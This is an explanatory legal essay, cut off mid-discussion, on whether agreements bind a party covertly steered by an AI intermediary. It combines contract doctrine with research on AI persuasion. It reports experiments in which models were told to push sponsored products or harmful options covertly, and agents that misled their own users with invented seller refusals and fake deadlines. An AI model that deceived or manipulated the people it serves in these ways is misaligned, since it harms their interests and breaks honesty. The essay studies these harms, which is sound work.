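# Are Agreements Valid When an AI Intermediary Covertly Influenced One Party?

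## The agreement, the intermediary and the meaning of "valid"

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. People have long made contracts through agents, lawyers and mediators, and now they also make them through AI systems. A claimant may ask a chatbot what a case is worth before settling it, a retailer may use software to negotiate with suppliers, and two people in a dispute may share an AI mediator. Here, *AI intermediary* means any AI system through which a party negotiates, whichever side it works for. *Covert influence* means steering a person's decision by a method or for a purpose that the person does not know about. The person steered is the *influenced party*, the other party to the agreement is the *counterparty*, and the company that builds or runs the system is its *provider*.

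Most of the law on whether the agreement binds the influenced party long predates AI intermediaries, so it helps to begin with what makes a contract and what it takes to undo one.

### How a contract forms

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of judge-made contract law. Under section 17, a contract normally requires a bargain with a "manifestation of mutual assent" and consideration. Assent usually takes the form of an offer and an acceptance. An offer shows a willingness to deal that justifies the other person in thinking that accepting will conclude the bargain. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for what it gets. In a settlement, the claimant gives up the claim and the defendant pays. English law requires the same elements, plus an intention to create legal relations. The Restatement does not require that intention, but a contract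 may not form if the parties make clear that they want no legal consequences.

The important word is "manifestation". Davis's (2017) course materials, *Contracts in United States Common Law*, illustrate it with a buyer who signs a document to purchase a condominium, believing that the document only reserves it. If a contract required a meeting of minds, a jury that believed the buyer would have to release him from the purchase. He is bound by it if a contract requires only outward assent, unless the seller committed fraud or other misconduct.

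Courts take the second view. In *Ray v. William G. Eurice & Bros.* (Maryland Court of Appeals, 1952), a couple and the builder of their planned house each had a set of specifications, and both sets bore the same date. The contract referred to the couple's five pages. The builder signed it, then refused to build to those specifications, saying he had thought his own three pages were attached. The trial judge sided with him, but the appeal court reversed and held the company to the contract its president had signed.

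The reason is that a counterparty cannot see what a signer is thinking, and nobody could rely on a contract if a private misunderstanding could undo it. Someone who signs after an AI system has distorted their reasoning has therefore still manifested assent, and any legal help must come through the exception for fraud and other misconduct.

### Who the intermediary acts for

An AI system cannot be a party to a contract, because it is not a legal person. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, explain that under current English law a contract formed through such a system binds whoever deployed it, much as if a human agent had made it. The rule is clear in simple cases, such as when a company uses software to bargain for it. They think it becomes harder to apply when a system reaches terms that no one foresaw or read, because a court then has to decide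 what the system's owner "knew".

Procurement has the plainest examples of AI negotiation, and the practice there is clearly past the trial stage. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes both companies and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms. Pactum, a vendor whose customers include Walmart, states in *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* that, by its own figures, $55 billion in spending passes through its software across more than 50 large firms.

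AI mediation is newer. Adri, a system from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, interviews each party in a private chat and then writes the first settlement proposal. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai launches Adri v2, a 24/7 asynchronous AI mediation platform* (2026) reports that each side votes on the proposal and can explain its vote to Adri in confidence. Adri can make up to 15 proposals over seven days. The base price is $299, and the founder, Renee Jackson, recommends the service for disputes under $25,000. Human mediation providers can watch a case through a dashboard that also shows them the private feedback. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the company added this human role after testers of the first, fully automated version asked for it. It also reports that the company's pilot programs were only beginning to produce case data in 2026. The parties exchange summaries of their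 intake chats and see each other's votes, but neither sees the other's feedback to Adri. Human mediators also hear each side in confidence, but Adri also writes the proposal from which both start, which gives it a good deal of power.

The third role, a party's private adviser, may be the most common, and it needs no special product. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, reports that more clients are turning to AI for legal guidance before they start with a lawyer. The lawyers in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that this gives clients unrealistically high expectations of their claims and makes cases harder to settle. Covert influence towards a low settlement would instead lower those expectations, by exploiting the same reliance on AI to judge what a claim is worth.

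How much the system decides also varies. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play trading games with one AI model in three forms. An adviser recommended each move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made moves the player could not veto. Players liked the adviser best but on average earned most with the delegate. The difference matters for contract law because a person with an adviser still makes the decision, and covert influence can distort it. A person with a delegate may never consider the terms, so the decision open to distortion is their earlier one to hand over the bargaining.

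### Void, voidable and binding

People who ask whether an agreement is "valid" may mean several things. A *void* contract never had legal effect. The textbook chapter *Real Assent* gives the example of a contract made under physical violence. A *voidable* contract is binding unless the wronged party chooses to cancel it. Lehman and Phelps list the usual grounds in *Voidable*: fraud, misrepresentation, mistake, duress, undue influence, lack of capacity and abuse of a fiduciary relationship (one in which a person must act for another's benefit). If no such ground exists, the contract simply binds. Courts have not always distinguished the two terms, and the old treatise section *Classes Of Contract As To Validity* warns that property can change hands even under a contract that courts call void.

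Fraud falls in the middle category. Williston, in *Time Allowed For Election Of Remedies*, part of a standard American treatise, says that if the deceived party does nothing, the agreement continues to fix both sides' rights. Cancelling it, which lawyers call avoidance or rescission, puts the parties back where they would have been without the contract. LegalVision's *Voidable contract* adds that the person who cancels must hand back the benefits received. The deceived party can instead let the contract stand and sue for deceit.

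*Election Defined* (Frey, 2026) illustrates the choice with an English case of 1871, *Clough v London and North Western Railway*. A piano company sold nine pianos for £205 to a man named Adams, who paid £68 and promised the rest within four months, but never intended to pay it. By the time the company discovered the fraud, the pianos had gone to Clough, supposedly Adams's shipping agent in Liverpool. The company pleaded in court that it was claiming its property back because of the fraud. That plea cancelled the sale permanently and returned ownership to the company. If the company had learned of the fraud and kept demanding the balance, it might have affirmed the sale, which would have been equally final.

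Affirmation is the first of the usual limits on avoidance. In the American version, *Acts Manifesting Election*, another section of Williston's treatise, states that a deceived party who accepts or demands a benefit under the deal after discovering the fraud may lose the right to cancel. Knowing the facts may not be enough to affirm. Frey points to a 2025 English decision, *URE Energy v Notting Hill Genesis*, in which a company kept its right to end a contract because it had not known it had that right.

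Delay is the second limit. Page writes in *Delay As Waiver* that waiting more than a reasonable time may waive the right to avoid, and cites a case where land lost value during the delay. English law appears more lenient. Frey reads it as having no general deadline of this kind, with delay counting only when it makes the party's choice unequivocal.

The third limit protects outsiders. The court in *Clough* recognised that a deceived seller can no longer cancel if an innocent third party acquires an interest in the property while the seller is still deciding whether to do so. This seldom matters where a settlement only moves money, but it can matter a great deal where the settlement transferred a house or a patent that someone else has since bought.

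The first two limits do not fit covert influence well, because the influenced party does not know there is anything to complain of. Under *Acts Manifesting Election*, delay before discovery does not bar cancellation. Williston's section *Generally Duress Makes A Contract Voidable* goes further for undue influence, stating that nothing the victim does while still under the influence can ratify the deal. The right to cancel may therefore last a long time without the party knowing of it. Once the party learns the truth, the same section requires them to act promptly, at least if they have benefited from the deal and must return the benefit.

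### Mara and Delta

An invented dispute makes it possible to compare how the doctrines apply. Mara claims $100,000 from a company called Delta. Her true chance of winning at trial is 60%, and a trial would cost each side $15,000, which neither recovers whatever the result. On average, then, a trial is worth

0.6 × $100,000 − $15,000 = $45,000

to Mara, and it costs Delta

0.6 × $100,000 + $15,000 = $75,000.

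Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial would. The gap of $30,000 is just the two sets of trial costs that they avoid, and an even split of it would put the settlement at $60,000. Mara talks the matter over with an AI intermediary and settles for $48,000. (The sums leave out her nerves and her time. If she dislikes risk, a trial is worth less than $45,000 to her.)

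The influence on her could have come from any of four sources:

- **A.** Delta's own negotiating AI steered her.
- **B.** Mara's own assistant steered her, and its provider has an undisclosed deal with Delta.
- **C.** A mediator shared by both sides steered her on its provider's secret instructions, of which Delta knew nothing.
- **D.** A shared mediator steered her although nobody had told it to, because its training favours quick settlement.

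It could also have used any of three tactics:

1. It told her, falsely, that claims like hers win 40% of the time.
2. It showed her real cases, accurately described, but chose mostly ones that claimants had lost.
3. It said nothing false and hid no cases, and worked through timing and framing. It might have held the offer back until the end of a long evening and then described a refusal as throwing away $48,000.

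Mara signed in all twelve versions of this dispute, so a contract formed under the outward test of assent. The argument is about whether she can cancel it or recover money in some other way.

The false statistic has the most visible effect. At 40%, a trial looks worth only $25,000 to her, so $48,000 looks like a gain of $23,000 when the real gain is $3,000. If she supposes that Delta also believes the 40%, she will put Delta's cost of a trial at $55,000 and the even split at $40,000, and will think she has done rather well. Each percentage point an intermediary takes off her estimate lowers the apparent value of a trial by $1,000.

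AI systems can already do this kind of calculation. Wolters Kluwer's mediation blog post *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* describes a test in which a model estimated the odds at trial, computed an expected value and proposed a settlement. In twelve past disputes, its figure came within 10% of the real one. The blogger carefully adjusted the prompts to get this result, so the test is a weak guide to new cases, but it shows how much a proposed settlement can depend on one estimated probability. According to Mediation Magazine, Jackson has so far been wary of having Adri rate the strength of a claim, partly for fear that a party would rely on the rating.

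The case is hard because the $48,000 settlement still leaves Mara $3,000 better off than going to trial. She got $12,000 less than an even split, but she had no right to an even split, and a tired or impatient claimant might have accepted $48,000 without any AI involved. Cancelling could even hurt her, because she would have to return $48,000 to get back a claim worth $45,000, and she would also have to pay for the dispute over cancellation. Cancelling makes sense only if she expects a better second offer, which is possible because Delta should be willing to pay up to $75,000.

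But Mara can say that the decision was hers and that someone interfered with it. If she had known her chances were 60%, she might have turned down $48,000 and held out. This complaint is easiest to state for the false statistic. With timing and framing, she may have known all the figures but lost some of her will to keep bargaining.

Mara's own sense of the deal would not settle much either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Two experimental runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The stakes were small, and the participants were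 volunteers who worked for the company that makes the models. Still, they could get a worse deal without being tricked and without noticing. Mara's $48,000 could be the result of covert influence or just weak bargaining, and she might be equally content either way.

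## What covert influence is, and how well AI systems exert it

How Mara came to accept the $48,000 determines whether she was steered or just bargained weakly. Research on AI persuasion provides some terms for the possibilities and a fair amount of evidence on how far AI systems can steer people without their noticing.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses *persuasion* to mean any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Rational persuasion* does this openly, with facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. If Mara's assistant points out that Delta has a strong witness, explains why a jury might believe him and suggests that she settle, it is using rational persuasion, even if the witness later turns out to be weak.

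*Manipulation* is persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning or weakens it. Telling Mara late at night that refusing would throw away $48,000 is manipulation because it relies on her tiredness and on most people's dislike of losses, and gives her no information about her claim. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The false 40% statistic is deception if somebody meant her to believe it. If the system just got the number wrong, it is a mistake, though perhaps one with its own legal consequences.

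*Coercion* takes options away, and it is rarely covert. If Delta threatened to get Mara fired unless she signed, she would know what Delta was doing and why. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish *nudging*, which changes how the options are arranged, for instance by making the "accept" button larger than the "decline" button. The line between nudging and manipulation is blurry, and an offer timed for the end of a long evening falls somewhere near it.

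The selected cases are harder to classify. Every case Mara saw was real, but the selection gave her a false idea of her odds, as a deceiver would want. This seems morally little different from using the false statistic. Contract law has traditionally given the difference more weight, because its rules on misrepresentation start from a false statement.

### What has to be hidden

A popular view in philosophy treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this view is of little use for AI until someone specifies what has to be hidden, which could be the influencer, the purpose or the method.

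The influencer is hidden if Mara thinks she is writing to a human claims handler but an AI system drafts the replies. This may be harmless. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues gave players no sign of whether a rival's offer came from a person or an AI, but a trade is worth the same whoever thought of it. If an undeclared AI author were enough for manipulation, much ordinary email would count as manipulation.

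The purpose is hidden if Mara's own assistant is secretly working to save Delta money. She gives its advice extra weight because she thinks it is on her side. The method is hidden if she knows that Delta's negotiating AI wants a low settlement but not that it picked the cases to discourage her. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes covertness in a similar way, as the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways an AI system is trying to change them. On that account, influence can be more or less covert, and knowing in general that "these systems are persuasive" does not make it open.

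Influence is covert if its purpose or method is hidden. Hiding only the influencer is not enough, although this will often conceal a purpose too. In Mara's dispute, Delta's own AI has an obvious purpose, so only its method can be covert. The assistant whose provider has a deal with Delta and the mediator with secret instructions both have hidden purposes, which taint even advice that looks sensible. The mediator that learned in training to favour quick settlement is different, because there may be no purpose behind that preference. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that systems might learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. A definition that required intent would miss such cases, which may be common.

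Covert influence and manipulation overlap but are not the same. A mediator who suggests lunch when tempers rise is influencing both sides in a way they may not notice, and few people would object. Manipulation can also be done openly, as when a relative uses guilt to pressure someone into signing an agreement.

### Covert influence and better bargaining

A skilled negotiator also changes what the other side does, usually without explaining how. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured what skill alone is worth when AI agents bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price; the buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. The baseline was a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining against itself. Zhu, Sun and colleagues then replaced one side with a weaker model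 and compared 39 deals that every pairing had completed.

Buyers with a weaker agent paid between 1.1% and about 2% more than in the baseline. Sellers with a weaker agent received 9.5% less on average and 14.13% less in the worst pairing. These are percentages of the sale price, so the proportional loss of profit was larger.

Those models are now old, but Anthropic's office market showed the same pattern with newer ones. For items that sold at least twice across its four runs, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

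These people lost money because their agents bargained less well, and some did not notice, but nobody had steered their decisions. Influence is better called covert when a party hides how it is influencing the other person's judgment, not when it only hides facts about its own position. Bargainers routinely hide their limits and deadlines, and haggling would hardly work otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller's agent asked for it. The seller's agent then set its price to match, in some cases above the retail price, and the buyer's agent accepted. The seller's agent was bargaining hard against a poor negotiator. If the buyer's agent had revealed the budget because its provider had a secret deal with the seller, the buyer would have overpaid by the same amount, but the cause would have been a hidden purpose rather than poor bargaining.

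The best experiment on the subject gives little support to the natural expectation that telling Mara about a hidden purpose would take away much of its power. That expectation makes disclosure look like a good test here, since Mara could know that Delta's AI is a better negotiator than she is and still do badly against it.

### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report two preregistered experiments, for which they filed their predictions and planned analyses beforehand. The 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers in the United States, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others, and a participant unaffected by the promotion would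 pick one about 20% of the time.

Each participant was in one of five conditions. In *search placement*, an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first without saying so. In *chat placement*, an AI assistant showed them first but described every book neutrally. In *persuasion*, the assistant had instructions to talk people into the sponsored books. *Labelled persuasion* added a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In *concealed persuasion*, the assistant had instructions to persuade subtly and hide that it was doing so. Participants in the four conditions with an assistant talked to one of five models: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek v3.2 (DeepSeek) or Qwen3 235b (Alibaba). The researchers found no significant differences between the models.

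| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

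Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, but instructing the assistants to persuade made a very large one. The label disclosed the purpose but not the method, and it lowered the rate by 5.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The assistants still promoted the books in almost the same way. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the advice they were getting.

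Participants who thought the system was biased named the books they believed it had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Detection failed mainly because few people noticed any bias. Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion condition and 14.6% in the concealed persuasion condition reported it. Those who did usually named the right books, with 80.1% accuracy under persuasion and 68.0% under concealed persuasion.

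The assistants seldom needed false claims to promote sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the rest, while plausible praise that nobody could check was 43 points more common. The tactics most closely associated with success were attaching warnings to the other books and describing them so flatly that there was no reason to want them. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that the warnings caused the choices. Still, these tactics resemble the selected court cases in Mara's dispute much more than they resemble the false statistic. A rule that prohibited only false statements would not cover most of what these assistants did.

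After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions, so people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Salvi and colleagues call the resulting drops modest. They are small in percentage points, but a drop of 5 points from about 35% means that, on balance, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. That average includes people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to feel cheated.

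### Did the steering cause the choice?

These rates describe groups, but a contract dispute concerns one person. Suppose a reader in the persuasion condition picked a sponsored book. The probability that she would have picked an unsponsored one without the persuasion is what statisticians call the *probability of necessity*.

Chat placement is the natural comparison, because it had the same kind of assistant and the same ordering of books, without the persuasion. Imagine 1,000 readers in each condition. With persuasion, 612 choose a sponsored book, and without it 268 do. If persuasion never puts anybody off, those 268 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and the other 344 did so because of the persuasion. The probability is then

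(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 ≈ 56%.

For concealed persuasion it is

(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 34%.

Both figures are lower bounds, because persuasion probably puts some people off. If 50 of the 268 disliked the sales talk and turned down a sponsored book they would otherwise have taken, then only 218 of the 612 would have chosen one anyway, persuasion changed the choices of the other 394, and the probability rises to 64%. The experiment cannot show how many people were put off, since nobody chose both with and without persuasion. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives formulas for the lowest and highest values that fit such data, and here the highest is 100% in both conditions.

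Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) describes how a federal court in California applied this standard in litigation over silicone breast implants. The court required proof that the implants at least doubled the risk of disease before anyone could attribute a particular woman's cancer to them. Doubling the risk corresponds to a lower bound of 50% on the probability that the implants were necessary for the disease. Ordinary persuasion would meet this standard because it multiplied the rate of sponsored choices by 2.3, but concealed persuasion would not, since it multiplied the rate by only 1.5.

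This is awkward for anyone in Mara's position. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker as well as harder to notice, and weaker persuasion is harder to blame for any one decision. A claimant who had only these statistics could not rule out that about two-thirds of the people who picked a sponsored book under concealed persuasion would have done so anyway. She would lose for lack of proof, even though the true figure might be well above 34%. (The tests of inducement in contract law may ask for less than this.)

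Based on the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, sampling error alone puts the 56% between about 48% and 63%, and the 34% between about 20% and 46%. The concealed condition was also tested in the second experiment, a few weeks after the one with chat placement, so comparing the two conditions assumes that their readers were alike.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Chat placement also promoted the sponsored books without disclosure, by putting them first. A claimant could reasonably argue that she was entitled to an honest assistant, with which people would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Measured against that 20%, the figure for concealed persuasion is (40.7 − 20) / 40.7, or about 51%, which is barely above the 50% threshold and could easily fall below it in a new sample.

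Facts about the individual can help too. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing people into groups may raise the lower bound on the probability that persuasion was necessary, sometimes dramatically. Suppose half of all readers are trusting and half are wary. Concealed persuasion raises the rate of sponsored choices from 25% to 70% among trusting readers and lowers it from 28.6% to 11.4% among wary ones. Across all readers, the rate still rises from 26.8% to 40.7%. But for a trusting reader who picked a sponsored book, the probability that persuasion was necessary is at least (70 − 25) / 70, or about 64%. Chat logs in which Mara defers to the AI at every turn might similarly raise the lower bound in her case, if somebody had data on people like her.

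### From books to bargains

Choosing a book differs greatly from settling a $100,000 claim. A reader has no counterparty, doesn't negotiate a price, and loses very little by picking one decent novel over another. Mara has good reason to be more careful, and she might think about the offer overnight or call a lawyer. But she cannot judge her odds at trial as easily as a reader can judge whether a book sounds interesting. Salvi and colleagues add that they tested one short session, and that repeated use could make people more trusting or more sceptical.

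Experiments on money decisions come somewhat closer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional choices and an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, people with such an adviser moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time. The paper gives two different rates for people with a neutral adviser, 28.3% and 35.8%. Adding established psychological tactics to the hidden aim did not increase these shifts, so the hidden aim accounted for most of the effect. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of the people whose adviser had only the hidden aim still found the adviser helpful.

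Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and got more mixed results. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, and instructed one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive or invent facts. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards and talked to no AI. On an investment task, both versions reversed people's views more often than the cards did, and the two did not differ significantly. On a health task, the version told not to deceive was no better than the cards at reversing views, and worse at strengthening the views people already held. A provider could therefore forbid lying and still get much of the effect, at least on financial questions, but success on one subject doesn't reliably predict success on another.

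Advice without a hidden goal may influence people much less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. This fits the small gap between search and chat placement in the book experiment, and conversation with an AI system does not seem to influence people much by itself.

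Experiments that put a disloyal assistant into a negotiation are still rare. In the master's thesis *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) had pairs of people role-play a corporate negotiation, with a helpful AI assistant on one side and an undermining one on the other. The undermining assistant reduced the rate of agreement, and the people who relied on it consistently failed to detect the deception. But the study had only 43 participants spread over several roles, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that such deception can happen. It also measured failed deals, whereas Mara's complaint is about a deal that succeeded.

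There is better evidence that agents mislead their own users when nobody has asked them to. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. In some of them, one agent could consult a user, who had to approve the final deal. The agent misled or pressured the user in 14.3% of those negotiations. One agent pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another announced a two-minute deadline in a game with no time limit. The rate ranged from 1.6% to 50% across models, and the behaviour did not improve payouts, so it looks more like a defect than a strategy. The users were simulated by AI, and a real person might have asked more questions. Even so, these are false statements about an offer that a party's own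 representative makes just before that party consents, without instruction from a provider or a counterparty.

A shared mediator may win consent even more easily. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. After some pairs reached a deal, an AI system interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted. The pairs accepted 87% of the time and were more satisfied with their final agreements than pairs without this help. The mediator was honest and useful, and its proposals rarely touched the price and mostly added terms the parties had not thought of. Yang and Nyarko take the acceptances as a sign that the new deals left at least one side better off and neither side worse off, which is a fair inference when the mediator is neutral. But Mara would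 probably also have accepted, and been just as satisfied, if the mediator had first lowered her estimate of her own chances.

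## False statements and silence: fraud and misrepresentation

Mara's most natural ground for cancelling the settlement is misrepresentation, which covers false statements and some kinds of silence. Under section 164 of the Restatement, she must show that Delta made a false assertion, that the assertion was fraudulent or material, that it induced her to agree, and that she was justified in relying on it. English law has broadly similar requirements. The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts published by an intergovernmental institute, would not normally govern a claim like Mara's, but they draw on many legal systems and treat some of these points differently.

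The rules are easiest to apply when Delta's own negotiating AI steered her, because Delta is then responsible for what the system told her. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own mistakes. The Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable.

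### Facts, opinions and sales talk

Section 159 defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that is "not in accord with the facts". Delta's system made one when it told Mara that claims like hers win 40% of the time, a false statement about past cases that court records can disprove. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether anyone knew the statistic was false.

A forecast is harder to challenge. If the system had said "I think you have a 40% chance", that would have been an opinion about a trial that had not happened. Section 169 generally does not protect people who rely on the other side's opinions, and American lawyers' ethics rules treat estimates of a claim's value as ordinary bargaining. But section 169 makes an exception when the listener reasonably believes that the speaker has special skill, judgment or objectivity. A system that appears to draw on thousands of judgments may fit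 this exception better than a human claims handler, whom nobody would think objective. Delta would reply that Mara knew whose system it was.

An opinion can also imply facts. Under section 168, a listener who does not know the underlying facts may be entitled to assume that the speaker knows enough to justify the opinion, and knows nothing that contradicts it. If Delta valued the claim on a 60% chance in its own file while its system gave her a figure of 40%, the forecast misrepresented what Delta knew. English courts reason similarly. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), Esso told a prospective tenant how much petrol a new station was likely to sell, and the estimate was far too high. The Court of Appeal held Esso liable, even though the estimate was only a forecast, because Esso had expertise that the tenant lacked.

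Under the commentary in UNIDROIT's *Chapter 3*, a mere "puff" in advertising or negotiation is not enough for fraud. "This is a great offer" is a puff. In the experiment with sponsored books, the assistants relied heavily on plausible praise that nobody could check, and much of it would probably count as puff too.

A promise can misstate a present fact. H2O's *Defenses*, a chapter of an online casebook, reprints *Sabo v. Delman* (New York, 1957). A shoe manufacturer's employee invented a machine and assigned his patent rights after the company's president promised to finance and promote it. He later alleged that the president had never meant to keep the promise. New York's highest court let the claim go to trial, because a person who makes a promise while secretly intending to break it misrepresents an existing fact. The same reasoning could cover a statement by Delta's system that an offer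 expires tonight, if Delta has already decided to renew it tomorrow.

### Silence and half-truths

The selected cases contain no false statements, so Mara has to complain about what the system left out. Page, in *Definition And Nature Of Non Disclosure*, distinguishes pure non-disclosure, where a party just keeps quiet, from misleading words or acts. Keeping quiet is usually allowed. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes the view that English law has been "traditionally hostile" to duties of disclosure.

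In the English case *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee of the claimant miscalculated the compensation due for delay to a ship because he had the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed the error, said nothing and settled. The court held the claimant to the settlement because the date was not a term of the contract, only a fact on which the claimant had based its decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on this case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) and stated the general rule that a party who knows the other is mistaken about such a fact may still hold them to the bargain.

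American law is somewhat stricter about silence, which section 161 of the Restatement treats as a false assertion in a few situations. One is where a party knows that disclosing a fact would correct the other's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and silence would breach good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing. vLex's *Fraud by Non-Disclosure* lists others, including a fiduciary relationship, an earlier statement that new information has made untrue, and a partial disclosure that creates a false impression.

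Partial disclosure, which lawyers call a half-truth, is the ground that best fits Mara's case. Chest of Books' *Fraud Is A False Representation Continued*, from an older American treatise, explains that suppressing a fact one ought to disclose amounts to representing "that what is disclosed is the whole truth". If Delta's system said "here are the cases most like yours" and left out most of the ones that claimants won, it implied that the selection was fair, which it would not have done by saying "here are some claims that failed".

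Delta has two good replies. The first is that everyone expects an advocate to cite the cases that help its side, so Mara should have taken the list as argument. This reply is weaker if Delta presented the system as a neutral research tool. The second is that the same treatise passage limits the rule to facts that are not equally within the other party's reach, and many court decisions are public. That reply is weaker if the cases came from Delta's private records of past claims.

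The selection itself may be fairly easy to prove. Suppose 60% of comparable claims succeed, and the system showed Mara 20 cases, at least 14 of which claimants lost. A random draw would include that many losses only about 0.65% of the time. Delta could reply that the system picked the cases for their similarity to hers, and a court would then have to compare them with the cases the system left out. Even so, a chat log and a case database give Mara better evidence than she would have had after a telephone call with a claims handler.

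### Whose knowledge makes it fraud?

Under section 162, an assertion is fraudulent if its maker intends it to induce agreement and knows it is false, lacks the confidence he expresses in it, or knows he does not have the basis he claims for it. Under English law since *Derry v Peek* (1889), a statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Article 3.2.5 of the UNIDROIT principles covers fraudulent statements and fraudulent non-disclosure, and according to its commentary, the test is whether the party meant to lead the other into error and gain by it. All three definitions depend on somebody's state of mind, and it is unclear whose should count when a language model generates a false statistic.

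*Quoine* is the best-known case on a similar question, although it concerned mistake, not fraud. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing orders that kept trade moving on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped creating new orders for trades between Ether and Bitcoin, and the old ones ran out. By 19 April so few were left that the exchange's software miscalculated the positions of two customers who had borrowed Ether, and automatically bought Ether at the best price available to repay their loans.

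That price came from a trading firm called B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to offer Ether at 10 Bitcoin each if there were too few orders to calculate a price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market price of about 0.04 Bitcoin each, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. It is voidable if that side only ought to have known of the mistake but also acted unconscionably. Four of the five judges held that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms, since the programs on both sides had traded exactly as designed. The buyers had only assumed, wrongly, that the exchange would work properly.

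The majority also held that B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge. The programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew or had reason to know, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken person would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. Anything he learned after that but before the trades would also count. But he had included the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the firm, he thought such trades unlikely, and he knew nothing of Quoine's failure until after the trades.

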